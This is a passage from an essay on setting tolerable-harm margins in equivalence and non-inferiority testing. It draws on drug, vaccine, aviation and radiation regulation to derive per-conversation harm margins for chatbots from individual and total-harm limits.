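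The FDA also told companies to consider the best estimate as well as the upper limit. It would not be reassured by a best estimate of 1.5, even if the interval ended below 1.8. The lower end of such an interval would be at least 1.25, so the drug would almost certainly be causing harm.

The rule allowed companies to pool trials they were already running, but according to Regier and colleagues, every new type of diabetes drug went through a dedicated trial. The dedicated trials typically had 5,000 to 15,000 patients and were planned to last three to five years. Companies recruited people at high risk of heart disease because events accumulate faster among them. The first six trials to report enrolled almost 50,000 people in total.

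All six drugs passed. Two also reduced major cardiovascular events, empagliflozin by 14% and liraglutide by 13%, and empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%. But patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure more often, a harm that the limits did not cover because the trial's main test did not count it. The trial of a similar drug, alogliptin, found an increase that was not statistically significant, while the largest trial of a drug in that class found no such effect. By the start of 2018, nine trials had reported, 13 were under way and four had ended early, according to *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes* (2018). Every completed trial had met its non-inferiority target.

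Experts disagree about whether the rule was worthwhile. Regier and colleagues interviewed ten specialists. Steven Nissen, whom they call the architect of the system, promised to "fight like a demon" against anyone who tried to roll it back. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association thought that the trials had taught doctors very little about heart disease, despite the enormous commitment of people, time and money. Other critics listed research that could have used the same resources, such as direct comparisons between diabetes drugs. At least one large company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, had left the field, and Regier and colleagues blame the expense for falling investment at others. The FDA had since cleared rosiglitazone, the drug that had prompted the rule.

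The British pharmacy service SPS reports, in *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*, that a think tank of academics, companies and regulators proposed in February 2018 to keep only the stricter limit. A drug would then have to rule out 1.3 before approval. That October, an FDA panel voted to continue the trials but improve them, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*.

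The FDA nevertheless dropped the uniform requirement in March 2020. The draft that replaced it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), gives as its main reason that none of the trials had found an increased risk of the events they tracked, which come from blocked blood vessels. It adds that the agency's advisers wanted safety data on more than those events, and wanted trials after approval to follow up specific warning signs rather than be required for every drug. In a press release, the FDA (2020) said the old rule had produced reassuring information for millions of patients.

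The replacement sets minimum patient numbers instead of a margin. Under it, companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in their late-stage trials, including 1,500 people who take it for a year and 500 who take it for two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. These numbers still imply a margin, though a looser one. Suppose the patients have 10 major cardiovascular events per 1,000 each year, and the comparison group is as large as the drug group. The trials would record about 80 events, which is roughly enough to rule out a doubling of risk but far too few to rule out a ratio of 1.3. The FDA can still ask a company to rule out a specific level of risk when earlier studies raise concerns.

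Dropping the rule after so many drugs had passed was reasonable, since each pass made it less likely that the next drug of a similar type would be dangerous. But this argument depends on the drugs working in the same way. It is less clear how far a good result for one chatbot applies to its successor, which may talk to people quite differently.

### What a ratio of 1.3 means in people

Because it is a ratio, a limit of 1.3 allows more extra harm where the harm is already common. A group of patients with serious heart disease might have 40 major events per 1,000 people each year, while a healthier group might have 5. The lower rate is realistic. Patients in TOSCA, one of the diabetes trials, had only about 3 non-fatal heart attacks and 2.5 non-fatal strokes per 1,000 people each year, according to *Cardiovascular and mortality events in type 2 diabetes cardiovascular outcomes trials*.

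| Events per 1,000 patients per year without the drug | Extra events at a ratio of 1.3 | Extra events at a ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |

If a million people took the drug, a ratio of 1.3 would mean 12,000 extra events a year in the first group and 1,500 in the second. The same ratio in the invented chatbot trial, where 50 people per 1,000 pass the depression threshold anyway, would allow 15 extra cases per 1,000.

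Regulators still have a good reason to use ratios. In the FDA's experience, a drug's relative effect on outcomes such as death often varies less between populations than its absolute effect. A drug that halves the risk may cut it from 10% to 5% in sicker patients and from 6% to 3% in healthier ones. A researcher who has measured the ratio in the sicker group can then make a fair estimate of the absolute effect in the healthier group, whereas assuming the same 5-point reduction would overstate it.

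An absolute margin can also become too generous if fewer patients have an event than expected. Suppose researchers expect 10% of the comparison group to have an event and set a margin of 3 percentage points, which allows a risk ratio of 1.3. If only 4% have one, the same margin allows a risk ratio of 1.75. This happens in practice. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the event rates observed in the trials, and one cardiovascular trial in four came out differently. It recommends setting both an absolute and a relative margin.

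That would be sensible for AI systems too, although the two margins have different uses. The ratio helps researchers apply a result from the people they studied to the people who use the product. Whoever decides how much harm to accept needs the absolute number.

### Ruling out a rare harm

Heart attacks were common enough in the diabetes trials to study. An increase in a rare harm is more difficult to rule out, and two episodes show how regulators and companies have dealt with this problem.

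In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it in the United States after researchers linked it to intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants. Merck later had to show that the problem would not recur with its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. Its Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) randomly assigned infants to three doses of vaccine or placebo. An independent board reviewed cases as they arose and could stop the trial if too many appeared in the vaccine group. To pass, the trial also had to show that the upper confidence limit of the risk ratio for intussusception in the 42 days after any dose was 10 or below.

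Vesikari and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. Among about 68,000 infants, there were six cases within 42 days of a dose in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. The risk ratio, adjusted for the repeated checks, was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The vaccine passed, but the interval was very wide because there were so few cases. At the placebo group's rate, a ratio of 6.4 would mean about eight extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's extra risk.

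The timing of the cases was more reassuring than the ratio. Most of the cases RotaShield caused came soon after the first dose, and no infant in the RotaTeq group had a case within 42 days of the first dose. If RotaTeq had caused one case per 10,000 infants in that period, a group of 34,000 would have had none only about 3% of the time. The trial was therefore good evidence that RotaTeq was not as harmful as RotaShield, but it could not exclude a much smaller harm. In 2014 Yih and colleagues found one in the records of vaccinated American infants, estimating that RotaTeq causes about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose. Doctors continue to use the vaccine because it prevents far more serious illness than it causes.

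The other episode concerns long-acting beta-agonists, inhaled drugs that open the airways of people with asthma. In a trial of about 26,000 people, published in 2006, 13 patients on the beta-agonist salmeterol died of asthma, compared with three on placebo. Doctors suspected that the drugs were safe when patients also inhaled a steroid, and in 2011 the FDA ordered each manufacturer to test this by comparing its combination of the two drugs with the steroid alone.

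Asthma deaths are so rare that no company could have run a trial large enough to count them. The trials instead counted deaths, insertions of a breathing tube and hospital admissions for asthma together, and the margin for adults and adolescents was a doubling of the risk. In the salmeterol trial, which Stempel and colleagues published in 2016, 11,679 people took either salmeterol combined with a steroid or the steroid alone for 26 weeks. Thirty-four people on the combination had a serious event, compared with 33 on the steroid alone. The hazard ratio, which is similar to a risk ratio but takes account of when events happen, was 1.03, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.66. The upper end of the interval was below 2, so the combination passed. With a background rate of nearly 6 events per 1,000 people, a margin of 2 would have allowed nearly 6 more per 1,000 in half a year.

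The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combination inhalers in December 2017. The following year, Busse and colleagues pooled the adult and adolescent trials, which included 36,010 people, and found a ratio of 1.09 for serious events, with an upper limit of 1.43. Two people died from asthma, both taking the combination, but that is too few deaths to show whether the drugs affect the risk of dying. The trials answer that question only if we assume that whatever causes extra deaths would also cause extra hospital admissions. This is plausible for asthma. Using low mood in chatbot users as a stand-in for suicide would need the same kind of justification, and the link there seems weaker.

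### Two warnings about convenient margins

None of these cases gives a general formula for acceptable harm, but the EMA's draft warns against setting any margin as large as the minimal clinically important difference, which is roughly the smallest change in a symptom that patients notice and care about. The EMA says a difference must be smaller than this to count as negligible. If patients notice a change of 5 points on a depression scale, a margin of 5 would let a treatment pass even if it made the average patient 4.9 points worse and many patients more than 5 points worse. For efficacy, the EMA also wants the margin to be considerably smaller than the benefit of the weakest treatment that doctors still regard as effective. It advises researchers to look for earlier trials in which experts judged a difference of a given size to be irrelevant, and to consult patients where such evidence is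 thin.

The EMA also warns against choosing a margin because a trial of affordable size can meet it. It says that if no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, researchers should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to show. Regulators do not always follow this demanding rule. The FDA accepts the loss of half a heart drug's benefit partly because a stricter limit would be impractical, and it seems unlikely that anyone chose a tenfold risk of bowel obstruction by asking parents what they would tolerate. Companies also seem to favor looser margins. When they asked the EMA for advice on margins in 2008 and 2009, the agency recommended a stricter one in 40% of its replies, according to *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*.

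A chatbot company with a budget for 1,000 people in each group would be just as tempted to choose a wide margin. If its product were harmless, it would have an almost 90% chance of passing by the regulators' 95% interval with a margin of 30 extra cases of depression per 1,000, but only about an 18% chance with a margin of 10. By the EMA's standard, a company that thought 10 extra cases per 1,000 would matter could not test against 30 and call the product safe. It would have to run a larger trial or say that it did not know whether the product was safe.

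## Other ways researchers justify a smallest effect of interest

Psychologists and health researchers have developed several methods for choosing a smallest effect of interest. They designed most of these to find the smallest benefit worth having or the smallest effect worth studying. The methods are less suited to a harm that reaches hundreds of millions of people without any of them noticing.

### The smallest change people notice

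In the anchor-based method, researchers give people the same questionnaire twice. The second time, they also ask whether people feel the same, better or worse. The answer is the anchor. Researchers then use the average change in score among people who report a small change as the smallest effect of interest.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes how Anvari and Lakens (2021) estimated the smallest noticeable change in mood on the PANAS, a common questionnaire with 20 items scored from 1 to 5. People filled it in twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed a little, a lot or not at all, which served as the anchor. Among those who said "a little", positive mood had changed by 0.26 points on average and negative mood by 0.28. Researchers testing whether a treatment makes a difference people can feel could therefore set the margin at about 0.3 points.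 Button and colleagues (2015) also used an anchor for the Beck Depression Inventory, and put the smallest important improvement at 17.5% of a patient's starting score.

This approach works well when an effect matters only if somebody notices it. Burriss and colleagues (2015) tested the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle in order to attract men. They measured 22 women and found that redness did increase, but by less than the naked eye can detect. The theory therefore failed, because men can't respond to a change they can't see.

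A harm can matter without anyone noticing it. Nobody can feel a one-in-ten-million rise in the risk of an emergency admission, and a user who becomes more confident in a false belief will probably feel better informed. Slow changes are also easy to miss. A chatbot that lowered a user's mood by 0.01 PANAS points a day would lower it by 0.3 points in a month, and by then the user might not remember how they felt at the start.

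Lakens suggests in the same chapter that most researchers would treat a shift of 0.001 SD as no effect, partly because it is too small for anyone to notice. That is reasonable when the aim is to test a psychological theory. But if mood is normally distributed and a billion people each moved down by 0.001 SD, about 100,000 more of them would fall below the original 5th percentile. Each of them would have moved only very slightly, so the count exaggerates how much any one person changed, but it is hard to be sure that the total effect is negligible.

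### Half a standard deviation

Anchoring requires a new survey for every questionnaire, so many researchers instead set the margin at half an SD, which requires only the spread of the scores. The rule became popular after Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich reported in 2003 that the smallest changes patients noticed were close to half an SD in most of the studies they reviewed.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compares its margin with the one the half-SD rule would give. Two language models adjusted the sound of a loudspeaker in response to requests such as "make it warmer", and 11 listeners rated the results of 30 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had an SD of 0.88, so the rule would have given a margin of 0.44 points, but the researchers chose a stricter margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the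 difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is within that margin, so the models passed. The exact margin matters little here because the worst outcome is music that sounds slightly wrong.

The rule would set far too wide a margin in the invented chatbot trial. Mood scores had an SD of 20 points on a 100-point scale, so the margin would be 10 points. If every user's mood fell by that much, the share of people below the original 5th percentile would rise from 5% to 12.6%, or 76 more people per 1,000. A developer could also widen the margin by recruiting a more varied group.

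### Asking experts

Researchers can also ask experts for the smallest difference that would change what they do, and use a typical answer as the margin. Experts can take account of harms that patients can't feel. A cardiologist, for example, knows that slightly raised blood pressure matters.

The answers may depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. A psychiatrist might dismiss one extra case of depression per 1,000 users, but worry about 100,000 extra cases among 100 million users, which is the same rate. People are often bad at adjusting for scale. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked members of the public how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Experts may do better in their own field, but a survey about chatbots should at least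 tell them how many people use the product, and state the harm both as a rate and as a total.

### What an earlier study could have detected

Researchers who repeat an experiment often have no margin to test against, because the original researchers never said what result would prove them wrong. Simonsohn (2015) proposed the "small telescopes" rule for this situation. If an astronomer reports a planet and a colleague with a larger telescope can't find it, the planet may still exist, but the first astronomer probably didn't see it. Simonsohn sets the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the true effect is smaller than that, the original study was too weak to provide good evidence for it.

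The original study's sample size determines the margin, which is 0.401 SD for a study with 30 people in each group. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of an experiment of that size by Zhong and Liljenquist (2006), who reported an effect of 0.53 SD. A replication with 47 people was inconclusive because it could not rule out an effect of 0.401 SD, but a much larger one could. If the true effect is zero, a replication needs about 2.5 times the original sample to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect as large as the margin.

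A similar rule uses the smallest observed effect that would have been significant in the original study, which is about 0.4 SD with 50 people in each group. Researchers can also use the smallest effect that studies of the usual size in their field can reliably detect. Lakens says a test against such a margin answers a "resource question". Researchers can use the result to judge whether they need larger studies, but not whether the effect matters.

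The small telescopes rule would be perverse if regulators used it for safety, because a weaker first study of a chatbot would let researchers ignore more harm in the next one. The invented trial, with 1,000 people in each group, had a 33% chance of detecting about 16 extra cases of depression per 1,000 users, so 16 would be the margin for the next trial. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 58 per 1,000.

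### How AI researchers chose their margins

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, mostly to compare models or ways of running them. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) says that researchers should base the margin on the intended use and fix it in advance, in the units of the outcome. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also requires a margin declared in advance to call a compressed model equivalent to the original. Many papers now set their margin in advance, but few explain why a smaller difference would not matter.

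*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives one of the better explanations for a smallest effect of interest. Gringras tested whether models become less safe when developers wrap them in a scaffold, which is software that organises how a model works on a task. Gringras gave six models four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, which the model answers separately before combining the results.

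Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Averaged over all the benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe when the models worked without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and multi-agent passed the equivalence test, and map-reduce failed. The table shows the change in the rate of safe answers, in percentage points.

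| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined | −0.8 (passes) | −0.8 (passes) | −7.3 |
| Social bias | −0.2 (passes) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (passes) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 (passes) | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Refusing only harmful requests | −5.2 | −0.5 (passes) | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because its gains in truthfulness partly cancelled its losses on social bias. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks passed. ReAct also passed overall, but both scaffolds would have failed with a margin of 1 point, because their 90% intervals extend to losses of 1.19 points for ReAct and 1.37 for multi-agent. Gringras ties the margin to a decision, but offers it as a judgement, without calculating how much harm a 2-point loss would cause.

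In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) used the same margin to try to show that the accuracy of a detector of AI-generated speech does not depend on what a speaker says or who the speaker is. Most of them work for Resemble AI, which makes the detector. They defended the margin by pointing out that three clinical trials had used wider ones: 3.5 points for blood clots or death, 8 points for children needing more antibiotics, and 12 points for control of HIV. But the doctors who ran those trials chose their margins for particular illnesses and treatments, so the comparison gives no basis for deciding how often a fraud detector may fail.

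A 2-point margin is large for this detector, which was wrong only 1.7% of the time overall. It misclassified 2.3% of recordings by speakers from west of the Mississippi and 1.3% of those by speakers from the east. The error rate was 77% higher for western speakers, yet the difference passed the test. Müller and colleagues also argued that the margin was strict because randomly splitting smaller sets of recordings could produce intervals wider than 2 points by chance alone. This shows that the margin was small for the amount of data they had, but not that a 2-point difference matters little to the people whose voices the detector judges.

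Other researchers chose margins that their samples could test. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose from a list of options and attach a probability to each. Brom used a margin of 2 points because that was about the smallest difference a test with 2,000 questions could rule out, and acknowledged that costs played no part. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared exam questions written by AI with real ones from the SAT, the American college admissions test. It used the conventional threshold for a small effect, 0.2 SD, and rejected 0.1 because that would require "impractically large samples". The EMA warns against this kind of reasoning. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points in task success rate, and the archived records contain no justification based on costs or statistical power.

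Zhang and Yang did not claim equivalence, but they derived exclusion bounds from their results, including 0.17, 0.34 and 0.43 SD for different comparisons. The size of a disagreement that matters surely doesn't double from one comparison to the next, so these bounds reflect each comparison's result and noise. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) were similarly careful, labelling their equivalence analysis exploratory in *PRISM*, a study of how changes to models' internal activity affect their use of tools.

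### Two percentage points over a billion conversations

A margin of 2 percentage points on the rate of unsafe answers would allow up to 20 million more of them across a billion conversations with one answer each, even though it sounds strict. The 0.8-point loss that Gringras measured for ReAct would mean 8 million more.

These totals are not forecasts, because benchmark questions are not a sample of what people ask chatbots. About 24% of the answers were unsafe even without a scaffold, but this does not mean that a billion ordinary conversations would contain 240 million unsafe answers. The benchmarks also count very different things as failures, including refusing to answer a harmless question.

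Question format also affects the results. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions in two formats. The models resisted flattering the user in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. This gap is almost ten times the margin, but part of it may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. Question format may also explain some of map-reduce's poor results, because that scaffold usually removed the answer options before passing on parts of the question.

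To turn a benchmark result into an estimate of harm, researchers would need to know how many real conversations resemble the benchmark and how often an unsafe answer hurts someone. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 resembles it, and one unsafe answer in 10,000 causes serious harm. A 2-percentage-point increase in the rate of unsafe answers would then harm two more people per billion conversations. If the figures were one in 10 and one in 100, the same increase would harm 20,000 more. The same margin could be acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second, and researchers cannot tell from the benchmark score which case applies.

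### Weighing costs and benefits

Anchors and the half-SD rule base the threshold on what one person can feel, and small telescopes bases it on what one study can detect. All three give the same threshold whether a product has a thousand users or a billion. Experts can consider the number of users if someone tells them, but only a cost-benefit calculation includes it in the formula.

In such a calculation, the smallest effect of interest is the smallest reduction in harm that is worth its cost. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a simple example. Suppose a programme that stops people touching their eyes costs $20 per person per year, and people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation. The programme is worth its cost only if it prevents at least half a day of irritation per person per year, so that is the smallest effect of interest.

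A more realistic example is mental training for drivers over 75. Viamonte, Ball and Kilgore (2006) put the cost of training at $247.50 per driver, the chance of an accident at 7.1% and the cost of an accident at $22,000. They found that training every driver was worthwhile if it cut the risk of a collision by 25%. Dividing the cost of training by the expected cost of accidents gives about 16%, which is lower. The difference may be because they also compared training every driver with training only after a screening test.

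The number of drivers cancels out of this calculation, because the cost of training rises with it just as the cost of accidents does. Many safeguards for AI systems are different, since retraining a model costs about the same however many people use it. If a safeguard costs C per year, the system has N conversations per year and each harmful event costs V, the safeguard pays for itself when it removes an added risk per conversation of at least

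δ = C / (N × V)

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and each event it prevents would have cost $10,000. To break even, it has to prevent 1,000 events a year. That is a reduction in risk of 1 in 50,000 per conversation for a system with 50 million conversations a year, and 1 in 50 million for a system with 50 billion.

Someone could also manipulate the formula's answer. A developer pays for the safeguard while users suffer most of the harm, so if it counted only its own losses, it would use a low V and get a wide margin. Honest estimates vary too. Economists valued a statistical life at $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 2000, and there is no accepted price for a slightly lower mood or a slightly more distorted view of politics. Brom notes that anyone for whom mistakes are expensive should use a margin below 2 points, and the arithmetic supports this. If a wrong action costs 100 times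 as much as having a person check a decision, 2 more errors per 100 decisions cost twice as much as checking all 100 by hand.

A decision-maker who would rather not put a price on each harm can instead decide how much total harm to accept and calculate a margin from that total.

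## Deriving a per-interaction margin from a limit on total harm

The total harm limit is the most additional harm per year, over all users, that a decision-maker will accept from a system. Dividing this limit, H, by the number of interactions per year, N, gives the margin:

δ = H / N

Regulators have long used similar reasoning for aircraft and radioactive materials. The examples here adapt it to chatbots, with illustrative limits.

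Suppose a decision-maker will accept at most 1,000 extra serious events a year, such as emergency hospital admissions, from a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day. That is 365 billion conversations a year, so

δ = 1,000 / 365,000,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2.7 in a billion per conversation. An added risk of one in ten million per conversation would be far too high by this standard, because it would cause 36,500 serious events a year.

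The margin applies to the average conversation. If only one conversation in 1,000 concerns health, and those conversations cause all the harm, the average health conversation could add a risk of 2.7 in a million before the total reached 1,000. Researchers who know which conversations cause the harm can therefore test only those, against a much larger margin.

### A margin for shifts on a scale

Shifts in mood can't be counted like events, so the decision-maker first has to convert them into a number of people. One way is to pick a clinical cut-off, such as the questionnaire score that indicates probable depression, and limit how many more people may score above it.

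Suppose a billion people use the chatbot, 5% of them already score above the cut-off, and the decision-maker will accept 10,000 more after a year of use. That is 0.00001 of all users. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off lies 1.645 SD above the average. When every score rises by a small amount s, the people who cross the cut-off are those who started less than s below it. They occupy a thin strip under the curve, with width s and a height equal to the curve's density at the cut-off:

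share who cross ≈ s × φ(1.645)

φ(1.645) = e^(−1.645² / 2) / √(2π) ≈ 0.103

The permitted shift is therefore 0.00001 / 0.103, or about 0.0001 SD per user per year. This is 0.002 points on the invented trial's 100-point mood scale. The half-SD rule would allow a shift 5,000 times as large.

The result depends on the cut-off. If only 1% of people exceed it, the density there is about 0.027, and the same limit permits a shift of almost 0.0004 SD. But crossing a higher cut-off usually means a more serious illness, so the decision-maker would probably set the limit below 10,000 extra people.

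If each user has one conversation per day, dividing the yearly shift of 0.0001 SD by 365 gives a margin of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ SD per conversation. This assumes that every conversation adds the same amount and that none of the effect fades. If the effect of each conversation disappeared after a week, only the last seven would matter at any time, and the margin would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ SD, or 52 times as large. The assumption of equal amounts also fails for harms that build up with use, such as emotional dependence. It is therefore safer to measure the shift over a year, where possible, and compare it directly with 0.0001 SD.

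The calculation also assumes that nobody shifts very far. If one user in 10,000 got worse by a full SD and nobody else changed, the average shift would still be 0.0001 SD, but about 21,000 people would cross the cut-off, which is twice the limit.

### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aircraft makers must show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe, usually the loss of the aircraft, has a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. British regulators laid the basis for this number in the 1960s while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the derivation.

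The regulators began with the rate of severe accidents, which was about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, and reasoned that systems on a new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To check this directly, they would have had to analyse every possible failure and add up the probabilities, which was impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potential failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the total:

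10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The last step is the weakest. In *System Design and Analysis*, an older version of the same guidance, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities acknowledged that they assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each at its limit, they would together cause one severe accident per million hours, ten times the target rate.

The FAA permits a higher probability of failure when the consequences are milder. It allows one in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that causes physical distress and perhaps injuries. A decision-maker could likewise set a much stricter limit on the total number of suicides caused by a chatbot than on the number of bad nights' sleep.

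The FAA also warns against relying on the number alone. Its guidance does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying engineering rules have been acceptably safe in service.

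Those engineering rules are hard to apply to AI. According to the JAA, the numerical method does not directly apply to software, because nobody can determine how many errors remain in a program or what kinds they are. This is at least as true of a language model. Researchers can still set a margin for the harm they observe among users, because they can measure that harm without listing everything that might cause it.

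### A radiation policy with two limits

A limit per flight hour does not cap total accidents, which grow with the hours flown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to control both the risk to each person and the total risk. In July 1990 it published a policy (Federal Register, 1990) on uses of radioactive material that were "below regulatory concern", meaning low enough in risk to be exempt from some or all controls. Candidates included consumer products such as smoke detectors, very weakly radioactive waste and land that was still slightly contaminated.

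The policy measured doses in millirem (thousandths of a rem), and added individual doses together to obtain a collective dose. If a million people each receive 1 millirem, the collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. The NRC assumed that each rem causes a fatal cancer in 5 people out of 10,000, and that this ratio holds even for tiny doses. Its limits therefore had these implications:

| Limit | Dose per year | Implied fatal cancers |
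|---|---|---|
| Average person in the most exposed group | 10 millirem | 5 per million people a year |
| The same, for widely distributed products | 1 millirem | 0.5 per million people a year |
| Whole population | 1,000 person-rem | 0.5 a year in total |

The NRC justified the individual limits by comparing them with risks that people already accept. Someone who moves from Washington to Denver receives 60 to 70 millirem more natural radiation each year, and a return flight across the United States adds about 5 millirem. The NRC set a lower individual limit for widely distributed products because one person might use several of them. For the collective limit, it argued that it and the companies it regulated had more useful work to do than reducing a dose that would cause less than one expected death a year. After a fuller analysis, the NRC could still exempt a use that exceeded the limits.

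If each person receives 1 millirem, the collective limit becomes the stricter one once more than a million people are exposed. But the NRC allowed companies to leave individual doses below 0.1 millirem out of the sum, because it thought including them would complicate the analysis and suggest false precision. If 300 million people each received 0.09 millirem, the policy would have counted the collective dose as zero, although it would be 27,000 person-rem, enough to cause 13 or 14 deaths a year by the NRC's assumption. A similar exclusion would defeat the purpose of a total limit for chatbots, because tiny risks might make up almost all of the harm. However, philosophers and scientists disagree about whether adding up such risks is legitimate.

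One member of the commission, Curtiss, supported the individual limits but wanted a collective limit of 100 person-rem rather than 1,000. Curtiss calculated that 15 exempted uses, each near the limit of 1,000, would together harm the health of 5 to 10 people a year. The chairman, Carr, replied that 1,000 was in line with the doses from products the public had already accepted. Smoke detectors produced a collective dose of 800 person-rem a year, watches with luminous tritium paint 1,200 and gas lantern mantles 8,600. Sales of these products are weak evidence that the public accepted the radiation, since probably few people who bought a lantern knew about it.

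Public concern led the NRC to begin talks with affected groups in February 1991 and to suspend the policy entirely that July. The talks ended in December because the agency could not get all the groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew it in August 1993. In its announcement, the NRC (1993) did not mention any error in the calculations. The episode is therefore poor evidence against using two limits, but it suggests that experts who choose a tolerable number of deaths need the consent of the people at risk.

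### Why a chatbot needs both limits

A decision-maker who sets only a total limit could accept a serious danger to a small group. If all 1,000 serious events happened among a million especially vulnerable users, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Setting only an individual limit could let the total become very large, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 per person per year would allow 10,000 serious events a year among a billion users.

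Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces and, through them, many risks to the public, recognises both problems. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that a low average risk can still add up to a total that society will not accept, and that a hazard with a low average risk can cause concern if it falls unfairly on vulnerable people, such as the young. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) argues that the operator of a dangerous plant may fail to meet its legal duties if it considers only one of the two kinds of risk.

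When someone discovers a fault in aircraft that are already flying, engineers consider two FAA guidelines when deciding whether it is a safety issue. For larger aircraft, these limits are 3 expected deaths over the remaining life of the fleet and a risk to each person of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They appear in the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, released as a draft in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

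Suppose a fault occurs once per million flight hours and leads to a crash one time in 1,000, and such a crash kills half of the 150 people on board. The risk to each person is 1 in 2 billion per flight hour, which is 200 times lower than the guideline for individual risk. But if 1,000 aircraft each fly 10 hours a day for another 20 years, they will fly 73 million hours and have about 73 faults. The expected number of deaths is 73 × 0.001 × 75, or about 5.5, which exceeds the guideline of 3 for total deaths. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, the same fault would cause 0.55 expected deaths and meet both guidelines.

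For a chatbot, the margin should be the smaller of two numbers:

δ = min( r / k, H / N )

Here r is the highest yearly risk that the decision-maker will accept for one person, and k is the number of conversations that person has in a year. The table uses an individual limit of a 1 in 100,000 risk of a serious event per year, a total limit of 1,000 events and one conversation per user per day. All margins are per billion conversations.

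| Users | Margin from the individual limit | Margin from the total limit | Stricter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 27 | 270 | 27 |
| 100 million | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 billion | 27 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The individual limit should protect people who use the chatbot far more than average, just as the NRC's policy focused on the most exposed group. A person who has 20 conversations a day has 7,300 a year. If each carries the same risk, the margin from the individual limit falls to 1.4 in a billion per conversation. For a system with a billion users, this is stricter than the margin from the total limit.

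Stanley and colleagues point out a common mistake in combining the two limits. Some companies divide the tolerable risk to one person by the number of people exposed. The risk that one person should have to tolerate does not depend on how many others face it, so only the total limit should account for the number of users.

### Growth, benefits and shared limits

Under a fixed total limit, the margin halves each time use doubles. A chatbot could therefore meet its margin at launch and exceed the smaller margin a few years later, even if neither the product nor the way people used it had changed. If the benefits have grown too, that is a reason to consider raising the total limit openly. Keeping the old margin would raise the limit automatically, without anyone deciding that the additional harm was acceptable.

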